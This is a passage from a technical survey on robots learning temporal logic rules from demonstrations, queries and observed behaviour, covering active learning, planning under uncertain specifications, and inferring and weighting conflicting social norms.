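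The full list contains many more formulas, so the learner needed 20 labels, including the first two. It needed 16 when it could also ask whether something required was missing. The user answered that the object should be delivered after a pickup, which became the formula G (pickup → F deliver). This formula is looser than the true rule, but it let the learner set aside formulas such as "X deliver", which accepts a run that ends with an undelivered object.

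### Finding a trace on which two formulas disagree

The learner first tries a fixed collection of up to 5,000 short traces. If none of them separates the two formulas, it searches step by step for a trace that does. After each step, it rewrites each formula as the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy.

For example, the two formulas might be (not glass) U plate and F plate. If the first step is {glass}, the first formula becomes "false", because the glass has arrived before the plate. The second is still F plate. If the next step is {plate}, the second formula becomes "true", so the trace {glass}, {plate} separates the two. The search tries shorter traces first, so it finds one of the shortest that separate the formulas, which makes the question easier to judge. If it runs out of new pairs of rewritten formulas without finding a difference, the original formulas are equivalent.

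When the learner has a model of the environment, it searches only traces that can occur there, so people don't have to judge impossible ones, such as a taxi delivering a passenger it never picked up.

### What the answers guarantee

Let N be the number of formulas within the size limit that differ in meaning. Roy and Huang prove that the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial sample and ends with a formula equivalent to the true rule. The result holds if the true rule is within the size limit, every answer is correct, and the search always finds a distinguishing trace when one exists.

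Correct answers never eliminate the true rule. Each question is about a trace on which two formulas disagree, so either answer eliminates at least one of them, along with every formula equivalent to it. The learner therefore asks at most N − 1 questions. It stops only when every remaining formula is equivalent to the hypothesis, and since the true rule always remains, the hypothesis must be equivalent to it.

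The bound is very pessimistic because it allows for answers that eliminate only one meaning at a time. If every answer halved the list, 23 questions would be enough for five million formulas.

In a known environment, the same argument shows only that the hypothesis and the true rule agree on every trace that can occur. For the taxi, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent in this sense. The difference would matter if someone reused the formula in a setting where delivery was possible without a pickup.

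Comparing the hypothesis with every rival can take a long time. If the learner stops early, it can test its final formula on P random traces that the person labels. Suppose the formula is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such traces. The chance that it still agrees with all P labels is at most

(1 − ε)^P ≤ e^(−εP).

With 60 traces and an ε of 5%, a formula that is wrong more than 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing. But 60 labels is several times what the learner usually needs to find the formula.

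### Thirty-six rules and a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 rules, with five runs for each. Twenty of the rules used three propositions and allowed any trace. The other 16 applied to four simulated environments: an office, a taxi and two small layouts with a key and a locked door. The teacher was a program that checked each trace against the true rule, so the tests did not include the mistakes or impatience of a human teacher.

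When the learner compared all rival formulas, it found one equivalent to the true rule in all 180 runs. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when any trace was allowed and 2.5 more in the environments. The second figure is probably too low, because some environment runs used only five labels in total, so the initial ten must have included repeats that the researchers counted once.

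When any trace was allowed, larger rules needed more labels, with the average total rising from 10.6 for size 2 to 20.9 for size 7. The learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas for size 7. One run with a size limit of 9 generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds, and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers always set the size limit one above the size of the true rule. A real user would not know that size. If the limit is too low, the learner may return a wrong formula that fits every label, and if the limit is too high, the search may not finish.

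They also tried a shortcut in which the learner compares the hypothesis with only three rival rules and stops if none leads to a question. The table shows how many runs found the true rule with this shortcut.

| Rivals compared first | Any trace allowed (100 runs) | Environments (80 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 92 | 40 |
| Most similar in behaviour | 64 | 40 |
| Least similar in behaviour | 100 | 41 |
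| Those whose question splits the list most evenly | 100 | 64 |

Choosing similar rival formulas often fails because the most similar ones tend to be the same rule written differently. This shortcut saved at most 2.5 labels per run when any trace was allowed and at most 3.8 in the environments, so it isn't worth using if the computer has time to compare all the formulas.

When any trace was allowed, random testing caught all 44 of the shortcut's failures within 60 tests. In the environments, it caught only 3 of 135 within 60 tests and 21 within 300. The wrong formulas it missed disagreed with the true rule on at most 0.2% of random runs. These disagreements could still matter, because a robot that plans to complete a task will often reach situations that random movement almost never reaches.

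### Hints about what is wrong

A label shows whether a run is acceptable but not why, so the learner can ask what kind of problem the run has: something undesired, something missing, a wrong order, an unfinished task, or something that happens too often or too rarely. It can then ask for the specific requirement.

Knowing the kind of problem reduced the number of labels by 10% when any trace was allowed and by 16% in the environments, provided that the learner searched matching formulas first. A specific requirement reduced the number by 12% and 13% in those two settings, on the rules for which the simulated teacher could give one. In practice, someone would have to translate the person's words into a formula. Roy and Huang suggest using a language model for this, but they assumed the translations were correct and did not test them.

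Searching matching formulas first is risky, because the learner tries other formulas only if no matching one fits the labels. With wrong hints about the kind of problem, success fell to 74 of 100 runs when any trace was allowed and 43 of 80 in the environments. With wrong specific requirements, it fell to 58 of 100. Not all of these failures matter. In one, the learner returned F G a instead of G F a, and these differ on finite traces only when the trace is empty.

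A correct hint saves little, so it seems safer to use hints only to rank the candidate rules, where a wrong hint cannot eliminate the true rule.

### Asking about the most uncertain execution

The earlier *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) adds questions to the Bayesian learner from the dinner table experiments. The robot performs the execution whose acceptability is most uncertain, meaning the one whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the formulas the execution satisfies.

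In the paper's example, the robot has learned that the bowl must go on the table and the fork must not. There is a 30% chance that the plate must also be placed before the bowl.

| Execution | Probability that it is acceptable |
|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 100% |
| Bowl only | 70% |
| Anything with the fork | 0% |

The robot therefore puts down the bowl without the plate and asks the person whether this is acceptable. If the person accepts, the plate is almost certainly optional. A robot designed only to be safe would always place the plate first, so it would never learn whether the plate was optional.

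In simulations, Shah and colleagues gave the learner two demonstrations and then let it ask about up to six executions it was uncertain about. They compared this with asking about random executions and with giving the same number of extra demonstrations. Asking about uncertain executions brought the learner's beliefs closest to the true formula, and the advantage grew with the number of questions. The learner that received only demonstrations was about as confident but less accurate. The researchers suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations led it to overly strict formulas, as happened with the fork and the spoon.

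Asking about random traces worked poorly because many of them give the learner little information. Roy and Huang's learner avoids this problem by asking only about traces on which two formulas disagree. Which of those traces it asked about mattered little. When the learner compared all rival formulas, asking the questions that split them most evenly needed only 3% fewer labels than taking the smallest rivals first.

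This is the only one of the four systems compared here that was tested with people answering the questions. Fifteen participants taught a robot arm in person, and 12 more did so by video link after the pandemic stopped in-person studies. Twenty-one taught a task with five objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order. The other six taught a task in which the plate had to be placed before the bowl, the cutlery was optional and the small plate was forbidden. Each participant gave two demonstrations and answered three questions, and the robot then set the table three times.

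It made no mistakes in these tests. The most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 participants on the first task and 2 of the 6 on the second, and wrong by a single clause for another six participants. A robot with a slightly wrong rule can still set the table correctly, for instance if an extra clause only fixes an order that is optional.

The study had no comparison group, so it does not show that three questions taught the robot more than three further demonstrations would have. The researchers also told participants what the task was, and people may find it harder to judge unusual executions when teaching their own preferences.

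### One example, one sentence and a few pictures

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) starts with only a command in English and a single demonstration. Its tool, LtlTalk, controls a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up coloured shapes.

LtlTalk generates rejected traces from the demonstration by assuming that people do no more than they need to. It rejects every shortened version of the demonstration, because the user would have stopped earlier if that had been enough. For the same reason, it rejects versions in which the user picks up fewer items. A solver then looks for five small formulas that fit these traces, preferring those whose parts match words in the command.

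For the command "take one red item from (7,4)", the candidates include taking one red item, taking any item, taking every red item, and crossing a wet tile before taking the red items. LtlTalk compares the two highest-ranked formulas and generates both a new layout and a new run, keeping them as simple as possible so that the user can judge them at a glance. In the first example, the robot takes a green triangle, the only item there. The user rejects this, which rules out "any item". In the second, the robot stays on dry tiles and takes one of two red items. The user accepts this, which rules out taking every red item and crossing a wet tile, so only the intended rule is left.

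Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks with known formulas, five times each. It asked 2.4 questions on average and found the correct formula in 38 of 50 runs. Before any questions, the correct formula ranked first in only 15 runs, but it was among the five candidates in 38. The questions therefore identified the correct formula whenever it was a candidate, and in all 12 failures it was missing from the list. Ten of these failures were on two tasks whose formulas exceeded the size limit.

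The sentence and the assumption about stopping both mattered a great deal. LtlTalk found the correct formula in 9 of 50 runs without the sentence, and in 16 without the assumption. The sentence was not always enough. Even with a higher size limit, LtlTalk turned "get one item from (1,2) and one from (3,1)" into a rule about doing these in order. That rule was shorter and fitted the one demonstration, and the correct formula was not among the candidates.

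A short list makes the method quick for the user, but the method cannot find a formula outside the list. Roy and Huang avoid this problem for rules within the size limit by listing them all, which requires more labels and much more memory.

### Questions about signals

With signals, a question can also help locate a threshold. Suppose a robot must always stay within some distance of a router, and the limit is between 0 and 10 metres. By asking whether a run that reaches 5 metres is acceptable, the learner can find out which half of the range contains the limit. Seven such questions, each halving the remaining range, narrow it to less than 8 centimetres, but no finite number of questions can determine the limit exactly.

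*Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Linard and Tumova, 2020) presents a method that learns STL formulas by generating signals and asking about them, and tests it on mobile robot navigation. The method uses both membership and equivalence queries and stores its current hypothesis as a decision tree. According to Roy and Huang, it settles on the right formula in experiments, but nobody has proved that it always does.

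The answers come from the system whose rule the learner is trying to discover, not from a person. *STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference*, a thesis proposal from KTH, suggests adding a human expert who would judge plotted signals, draw new examples, and look at a picture of everything the current formula allows. The picture would let the learner ask an equivalence query without showing the formula. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) combines demonstrations with English instructions, an approach closer to LtlTalk's.

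### Mistaken answers

These systems ask few questions, so each answer strongly affects the result. In Roy and Huang's learner, one wrong label permanently eliminates the true rule. If a person answers 95% of questions correctly and the learner asks 16, the chance that every answer is right is 44%. After a mistake, the learner may run out of formulas, which reveals the problem, or settle on a wrong formula that fits all the labels. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and a study with people to future work.

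Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 44% to 89% if mistakes were independent. But that takes 48 answers, and people who misunderstand a trace will often misunderstand it again. The questions may also be unusually hard, since traces that separate two similar rules are often borderline cases. A user who has never thought about picking up and delivering an object at the same moment may not have decided whether that is acceptable. An "unsure" button would help, because the learner could try another trace that separates the same two rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found this option useful when a language model answered the questions.

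In LtlTalk, a wrong answer can eliminate the correct formula from a list of only five, and the tool then assigns the wrong meaning to the user's command. When someone later gives a similar command, LtlTalk offers a ranked list of possible executions, and the user's choices can gradually correct the error by lowering the rank of bad interpretations.

In principle, the Bayesian learner tolerates mistaken answers best. Shah and colleagues assume that people judge every execution perfectly, but their likelihood never rules a formula out completely, so later answers can make a formula probable again after a mistaken answer. With only three questions, there are few later answers to do this. The robot also uses the mistaken belief to choose its next question, so it may perform an execution that does not test the mistake.

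## Acting while the rule is still uncertain

Questions narrow down the candidate formulas, but a robot often has to act before only one is left. The simplest policy is to follow the most probable formula and ignore the rest. Suppose, as in the earlier example, there is a 70% chance that only the bowl matters and a 30% chance that the plate must go down first. A robot that follows the more probable formula may put down the bowl alone, which has a 30% chance of being wrong. Placing the plate and then the bowl would satisfy both formulas.

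The most probable formula may not express the most probable rule. If two equivalent formulas express one rule and have probability 0.3 each, and a formula for a different rule has probability 0.4, a policy based on the most probable formula will follow the second rule, although the first has a total probability of 0.6.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) lets a robot plan for the whole posterior distribution over formulas that Bayesian inference produces. Satisfying a single formula has a clear meaning, but there are several reasonable definitions of satisfying a distribution over formulas.

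### Four criteria

Each criterion gives a plan +1 for a formula it satisfies and −1 for a formula it violates. They differ in which formulas count and how much:

- "Most likely" counts only the most probable formula.
- "Maximum coverage" counts every candidate formula equally.
- "Minimum regret" counts every formula in proportion to its probability.
- "Chance constrained" starts from a risk limit δ. It takes formulas in order of probability until their total reaches at least 1 − δ, then weights these by probability and ignores the others.

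The minimum regret score is twice the probability that the plan is acceptable, minus one, so the best plan under this criterion is the one most likely to be acceptable. Despite its name, the score is an average and does not guard against the worst case.

Suppose a robot has three candidate formulas for setting a dinner table: `G ¬glass` (probability 0.6), `F glass` (0.25), and `F glass ∧ F spoon` (0.15). Plan 1 leaves the glass off the table, which satisfies only the first formula. Plan 2 places the glass and the spoon, which satisfies the other two.

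| Criterion | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | −1 | Plan 1 |
| Maximum coverage | 1 − 2 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Plan 2 |
| Minimum regret | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Plan 1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35 | Plan 1 |

In the last row, the first formula falls short of the required 0.7, so the planner adds the second. No plan can satisfy both, because one forbids the glass and the other requires it. The score still ranks plan 1 higher, so the robot will follow that plan and have a 40% chance of being wrong, above the user's limit of 30%. The limit therefore caps the risk only if some plan satisfies all the selected formulas.

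If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, "most likely" still chooses plan 1, which is now acceptable with probability 0.45. Minimum regret switches to plan 2, which is acceptable with probability 0.55. The chance-constrained planner keeps the first two formulas, whose probabilities add up to 0.80, and drops the third. Plan 1 then wins by 0.45 to 0.35, so the planner picks the plan that is less likely to be acceptable.

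Maximum coverage can lead to much worse choices. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent had three candidate formulas with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and the third conflicted with the other two. Under maximum coverage, the agent satisfied the first two and ignored the one that was 80% likely to be correct. The researchers recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert and the aim is to satisfy as many experts as possible. For formulas inferred from demonstrations, they consider minimum regret the natural choice. They suggest the other two criteria when a few formulas hold most of the probability and computing time is limited.

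Minimum regret can over-constrain the robot when one formula is a stricter version of another, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their work on interactive training. A plan that satisfies the strict formula satisfies both, so it scores higher than a plan that satisfies only the looser one, even if the strict formula has a probability of only 1%. The robot will always put the fork before the spoon if any candidate formula requires it and none forbids it. The criterion also doesn't penalize extra effort, and it treats every violation as equally bad, whether the robot swaps two pieces of cutlery or knocks over a candle.

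### Turning many formulas into one decision process

The robot cannot choose its next move from the current state of the table alone. A table with a plate and a bowl looks the same whichever was placed first, but one order may have broken a rule. Shah and colleagues therefore track what each formula still requires by rewriting it after each step, as Roy and Huang's learner does.

In the plate-and-bowl example, both formulas require the bowl and forbid the fork. The strict one also requires the plate to come before the bowl. The table shows every possible situation, with rewards under the minimum-regret criterion.

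| Placed so far | Strict formula (0.3) still requires | Loose formula (0.7) still requires | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | plate before bowl, no fork | bowl, no fork | 0 |
| Plate | bowl, no fork | bowl, no fork | 0 |
| Plate, then bowl | no fork | no fork | 1 |
| Bowl first | violated | no fork | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Fork | violated | violated | −1 |

The strict formula can be in four conditions and the loose one in three, but only five of the 12 combinations can occur. For example, no run can satisfy the strict formula and violate the loose one. The program never creates the impossible combinations because it starts from the first row and adds only combinations that some next step can reach.

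The reward comes at the end, once the run has satisfied each formula, violated it, or left only its prohibitions to obey. This works for formulas that combine prohibitions with goals that a finite run can complete, but not for rules such as one requiring the agent to keep returning to a charger forever.

The final step is to pair each of these combinations with each physical state of the environment. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with a reward, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

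In the worst case, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of formulas. Shah and colleagues' dinner-table posterior had 25 formulas. The most probable one needs 193 states on its own, and 25 unrelated formulas of that size would give about 10⁵⁷ combinations. The actual number was 3,025, because the formulas have much in common. The table has 2⁸ = 256 states, one for each set of pieces in place, so multiplying the two gives 774,400 states in total.

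The researchers solved this with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Whenever the robot places a piece, the program calculates how that move would have changed all 3,025 combinations and updates its estimates for all of them. With these extra updates, the agent learned faster and its performance varied less between training runs.

### Setting the table with the wrong favourite

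For the experiment, Shah and colleagues chose the posterior from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. The true formula was only the fourth most probable. They trained a policy for each criterion except maximum coverage, in a simulation where each attempt to place a piece succeeded 80% of the time. They then ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

| Criterion | Formulas | Combinations | Successes on robot (of 20) | Successes in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders in simulation |
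|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 20 | 19,997 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 20 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 20 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 12 | 9,920 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, and the robot that followed it failed about half the time, as would be expected if it placed two stacked pieces in random order.

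With a risk limit of 0.3, the planner used only the three most probable formulas, which did not include the true one. It still succeeded in all but 13 simulated runs, presumably because the three formulas together contained every ordering rule that mattered.

There are 6,720 correct orders for the eight pieces. The minimum regret policy used fewer than a third of them, because it also obeyed false ordering rules from unlikely formulas. The policy with a risk limit of 0.3 used up to 73% of them and needed about a ninth as many combinations, but it failed in 10 more of the 20,000 simulated runs. For setting a table, that seems a good trade-off. The gap between three failures and five is too small to mean anything, and the 20 runs on the robot cannot distinguish these three policies.

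Shah and colleagues also used minimum regret in the interactive training study, which helps explain why that robot set the table correctly even when its most probable formula was slightly wrong.

### Refusing to act

All four criteria return a plan, however doubtful it is. In the example with probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the better of the two plans has only a 55% chance of being acceptable, so it might be sensible for the robot to stop and ask.

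*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates English instructions into temporal logic but returns nothing if the formula is too uncertain. The system translates the formula back into English to compare it with the instruction, checks whether repeated translations agree, and combines the results into an uncertainty score.

To set the cut-off, they use n instructions whose correct formulas they know. They choose the most permissive cut-off for which

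(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the user will tolerate. With 99 instructions and an α of 5%, the cut-off may let through at most four wrong formulas. If new instructions come from the same source as these 99, the average chance that the system accepts a wrong formula is then at most 5%. The percentage is a share of all instructions, including those the system refuses. A system that accepts only one instruction in ten could be wrong about half of them and still meet the limit.

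The table-setting robot weighs several formulas when it plans, which Wang and colleagues assume a planner cannot do. The two approaches could be combined in a robot that plans for its whole belief over formulas and refuses to act when even its best plan is too likely to be unacceptable.

### Planning around other people

The table-setting robot works alone, but in a shared kitchen someone may borrow the bowl while the robot is still setting the table. For such settings, reactive synthesis builds a controller that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does.

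A learned formula can fit every trace even when no controller can guarantee it. Kouteili and colleagues passed their mined formulas to synthesis tools. Of the 51 formulas that ATLAS mined without a template, 12 could not be satisfied by any controller and the rest were trivial. One of the 12 required a particular sender to eventually make a request, which the controller cannot bring about. All 98 formulas from GR1Mine had a controller, because its template separates guarantees from assumptions about the environment. However, the existence of a controller does not show that a formula is the intended rule.

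Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn a probabilistic automaton like that of Baert and colleagues in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*. Its probabilities reflect how often people took each branch, not how likely a rule is to be correct, as a posterior would. The planner treats rarer branches as acceptable but less preferred.

Their learner merges states of a tree of traces, much like Rahmani and Fu's algorithm, and the user sets how aggressively it merges. They tested it on the five demonstrations of the robot that has to dry off before recharging. With cautious merging, it learned that the robot must recharge and must dry off first. It also learned that the robot must recharge one step after leaving the drying tile, because that happened in every demonstration that used a drying tile. With aggressive merging, it learned that the robot must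 recharge, but not the rules about lava and drying.

To prevent this, the user supplies a safety formula. The learner can remove unsafe behaviour from the finished automaton, but it then has to rescale the remaining probabilities, which distorts the preferences. Alternatively, it can label each state with its progress through the safety formula and merge only states with the same label. Both methods guarantee that the automaton accepts no unsafe trace. In the drying example, the second method produced a smaller automaton, and the error in its probabilities was about 22 times lower. However, the safety formula in this test required the robot to avoid lava and not to recharge while wet, so the user had to supply the same rule that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had set out to infer.

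The planner then models the task as a turn-based game between the robot and an environment that makes the worst possible moves. It searches for strategies that always complete the task and compares them by the robot's costs and by how far they depart from the demonstrators' preferences. Suppose the environment can force one of two situations. In the first, the robot gets a cost of 5 and a preference penalty of 5, or (5, 5). In the second, the robot can choose between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Before it knows which situation will arise, the robot can guarantee no worse than (5, 10) or (10, 5). Neither is better on both counts, so the planner presents both to the user.

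In a cocktail-making test, a robot arm had to pour two liquors in either order and then a third, while a person could borrow the bottles. From three demonstrations and a safety formula, Watanabe and colleagues obtained two strategies. One guaranteed a shorter distance, and the other stayed closer to the preferred order. In one run, the robot moved a bottle in advance to save travel in case the person borrowed another. Calculating the possible trade-offs took about eight minutes, and a game with three moving agents took 27 minutes. In another test, a simulated underwater robot had to catch moving fish and visit a shipwreck. It completed all 1,000 runs against random opponents within the guaranteed limits.

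These guarantees cover only the formula as written. The requirement for the cocktail was never to use the third liquor before the other two. The published formula is

G (third → X (not first and not second)),

which forbids the first two only at the very next step. On its own, it would accept a robot that poured the third liquor, paused, and then poured the first.

### When the true rule is not on the list

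If the prior leaves out the true rule, as the single-chain prior does for tasks whose steps can be done in any order, the posterior still adds up to 1, so all the probability goes to incorrect rules.

Suppose the true rule is that the table needs either a glass or a mug, which the template of Shah and colleagues cannot express. Ten people demonstrate the task, five with only a glass and five with only a mug. Five demonstrations violate any formula that requires the glass, and the other five violate any formula that requires the mug, so the posterior concentrates on formulas that require neither. A robot that plans for minimum regret may then leave out both, with a calculated probability of nearly 100% that this is acceptable. Planning with the whole posterior does not help, because none of the likely formulas requires at least one of the two.

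In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with numerical cost functions. They point out that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. Their robot also estimates β, a measure of how closely the person's behaviour fits a hypothesis. At β = 0, the behaviour looks random under that hypothesis. If β is low for every hypothesis, the person probably cares about something the robot cannot represent.

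They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot could represent only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. In one layout, no hypothesis explained the demonstrations, and β was correctly low for all of them. In another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence from such a path that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

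Bobu and colleagues warn that such confusion becomes more likely as the set of hypotheses grows more expressive, since some hypothesis will nearly always fit. Temporal logic is very expressive. In the glass-or-mug example, the formula that requires neither item fits all ten demonstrations, so checking which formulas they satisfy would not reveal the problem. A model of how people behave under each formula could reveal it. If both items were optional and people included each one independently half the time, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten demonstrations included exactly one.

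## Inferring social norms from observed behaviour

Someone demonstrating a task is trying to satisfy the rule, whereas people who follow social norms are usually pursuing other goals at the same time. Suppose an office expects people to wash their cups before leaving the kitchen and to arrive at meetings on time. Most people wash their cups on most days, a few never do, and someone who is late for a meeting leaves a dirty cup in the sink. The late person's dirty cup is only weak evidence against the washing norm, because that person may accept the norm but care more about being on time.

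*Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes two difficulties that arise when norms conflict. The learner has to infer how much each norm matters as well as what the norms are, and the behaviour it sees may be a compromise between norms that nobody could satisfy together. A more basic problem is that people may do something, such as wash their cups, for reasons unrelated to any norm.

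### Counting violations step by step

A true-or-false verdict is not very informative about a norm that everyone breaks occasionally. The formula "G clear" is false whether a sleeve crosses the centrepiece once or an elbow rests there all evening. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore gave every trace a violation cost, which is the smallest number of time steps one must delete for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula. Each deleted step t is weighted by γ^t, where γ is slightly less than 1, so the total stays finite even if a run never ends.

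To find the deletions with the lowest total penalty, the method converts the formula into an automaton and adds a choice at every step. "Keep" lets the automaton read the step as usual. "Suspend" leaves the automaton in its current state and adds a penalty. The table shows the choices with the lowest total penalty for (not bowl) U plate when someone puts down the bowl too early.

| Step | Observed | Choice | Automaton afterwards | Cost |
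|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | keep | waiting for the plate | 0 |
| 1 | {bowl} | suspend | waiting for the plate | γ |
| 2 | {bowl} | suspend | waiting for the plate | γ² |
| 3 | {plate, bowl} | keep | satisfied | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the total is 1.97. Keeping step 1 would put the automaton in a state from which it could never accept, and the method assigns such states the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

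The cost measures how long a violation lasts, not how serious it is. Leaving a bowl without a plate for ten steps has about five times the cost of leaving it without one for two steps, while knocking over a candle has no higher cost than any other violation that lasts one step.

A formula's score is the violation cost of the observed behaviour minus that of an agent acting at random, so lower scores are better. The formula "true" scores zero because nobody can violate it. Kasenberg and Scheutz tried two versions of the score. The state-based version uses the states the demonstrator reached. The action-based version builds a policy that copies the demonstrator's actions in every situation they encountered and acts at random elsewhere, then calculates its expected cost. Neither version calculates what an optimal agent would do, although Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe the method as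 comparing an optimal agent with a random one.

### Searching with a genetic algorithm

Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for short formulas that scored well. Their genetic algorithm started with 100 formulas, swapped and altered parts of them, and kept the best for the next round, for 50 rounds. The user then has to choose among the formulas for which the run found no alternative that was both shorter and better-scoring. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the search 20 times on each of two small problems and considered only formulas that begin with G.

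The first problem has a good state and a bad state. An agent can reach the good state only by trying, which works 1% of the time. The demonstrator wanted "G good" and always tried, but nearly always ended up in the bad state. With the action-based score, all 20 runs returned "G good". With the state-based score, only two did, and the other 18 returned "G false", which no behaviour can satisfy. The paper reports the same score, −0.31, for both formulas. By its definitions, "G false" should score zero, because a random agent violates it exactly as much as the demonstrator. Part of this failure may therefore come from the calculation.

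In the second problem, a robot vacuums a dirty room and has to stop regularly to recharge. The intended rule was to keep vacuuming until the room is clean:

G ((X vacuum) U roomClean).

None of the runs returned this formula. All of them returned "G roomClean" and "G F roomClean", correctly inferring a goal that the demonstrator never reached, since the demonstrations ended with some dirt still on the floor. "G F roomClean" is also shorter than the intended rule and scored slightly better (−75.16 against −75.11). Kasenberg and Scheutz say that "G roomClean" arguably describes the behaviour better, since it is simpler and leads to the same actions. That is true in this room, but if a person sometimes cleaned by hand, a robot following "G F roomClean" could stay in its dock, while the intended rule would still require it to vacuum whenever the room was dirty.

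With the action-based score, the search took about six minutes on the two-state problem and nine hours on the 77-state vacuum problem. The time for each update grows with the square of the number of states, and the researchers call the method intractable for much larger problems. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia add that the method produces no likelihoods, so a Bayesian learner cannot use its scores.

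### Conflicting norms

The vacuuming robot can't satisfy "G roomClean" for long, because its battery runs down and people keep making a mess. A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying all its norms is useless here, since that probability is zero whatever the robot does. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a weight and multiply the cost of suspending it by that weight. The robot then minimises the total. Their example has four norms:

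- keep all rooms clean (weight 1);
- do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5);
- avoid damage to yourself (weight 200);
- do not let people come to harm (weight 40,000).

The robot finds broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming it up will damage the robot, and leaving it may injure a person, who has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. In one scenario, these are the only options. In another, the robot can also warn the person, who is probably on the phone.

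| Option | Violation cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the glass for one step | 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Warn the person and never clean it up | 0.99 × 0.8 × 5 + 100 = 103.96 |

The robot vacuums up the glass despite the damage if it cannot give a warning, but if it can, it interrupts the call to do so and then leaves the glass on the floor forever. The 100 in the last row is the penalty for suspending the cleaning norm at every future step, which is 1/(1 − 0.99). If γ were 0.999, this would be 1,000, and vacuuming would have the lowest total penalty. Whether the glass stays on the floor therefore depends on γ, whose main purpose is to keep the sums finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

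The planner also scales badly. It decides separately whether to suspend each norm, so ten norms give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at every step.

The researchers chose these weights by hand. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz take the norms as given and infer the weights from behaviour instead. Their algorithm adjusts the weights until the best policy under those weights is as close as possible to the observed one. This can only work if the observed agent faced real conflicts between norms, and each conflict gives little information about the weights. If someone picks up broken glass and cuts a finger, we learn that they care more about the risk to others than about the cut, but not how much more. Kasenberg's 2018 summary still lists learning the norms and the weights together as future work.

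Other researchers choose which norms to apply instead of assigning penalties to violations. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives the example of an employee who must not disclose confidential information to other companies but must share information with a partner company about a joint project. Its method adopts a set of important norms that do not conflict. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses higher-order norms to determine when other obligations apply, depending on what the agent believes. Both represent obligation explicitly. LTL has no operator for obligation, as Kasenberg points out, so "G roomClean" could equally mean that the room must always be clean or that it always happens to be.

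### Norms shared by several agents

Watching a whole community gives a learner more evidence than watching one person. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated agents that collect apples beside a river in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. The apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Some land belongs to particular agents, and agents have visible roles such as farmer and cleaner.

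Their rules come in two forms. A prohibition forbids an action that has a certain result, such as moving onto a cell that contains apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. These rules have variables, so one rule covers every agent and every cell, whereas an LTL formula needs a separate proposition for each. Deadlines are also built in, while plain LTL needs a long chain of X operators to express "within 20 steps". However, the rules cannot nest temporal operators as LTL can.

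The learner assumes that everyone knows the norms and otherwise pursues their own interests. For each possible norm, it uses planning to compute the value Q of each action to such an agent, and makes the action's probability proportional to e^Q. Suppose taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0. Without a norm against taking apples, the agent walks past 27% of the time. If a norm lowers the value of taking the apple to −2, the agent walks past 88% of the time. Each time someone walks past, the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of 3.3. If there are no apples, walking past is equally likely with or without the norm, so it provides no evidence.

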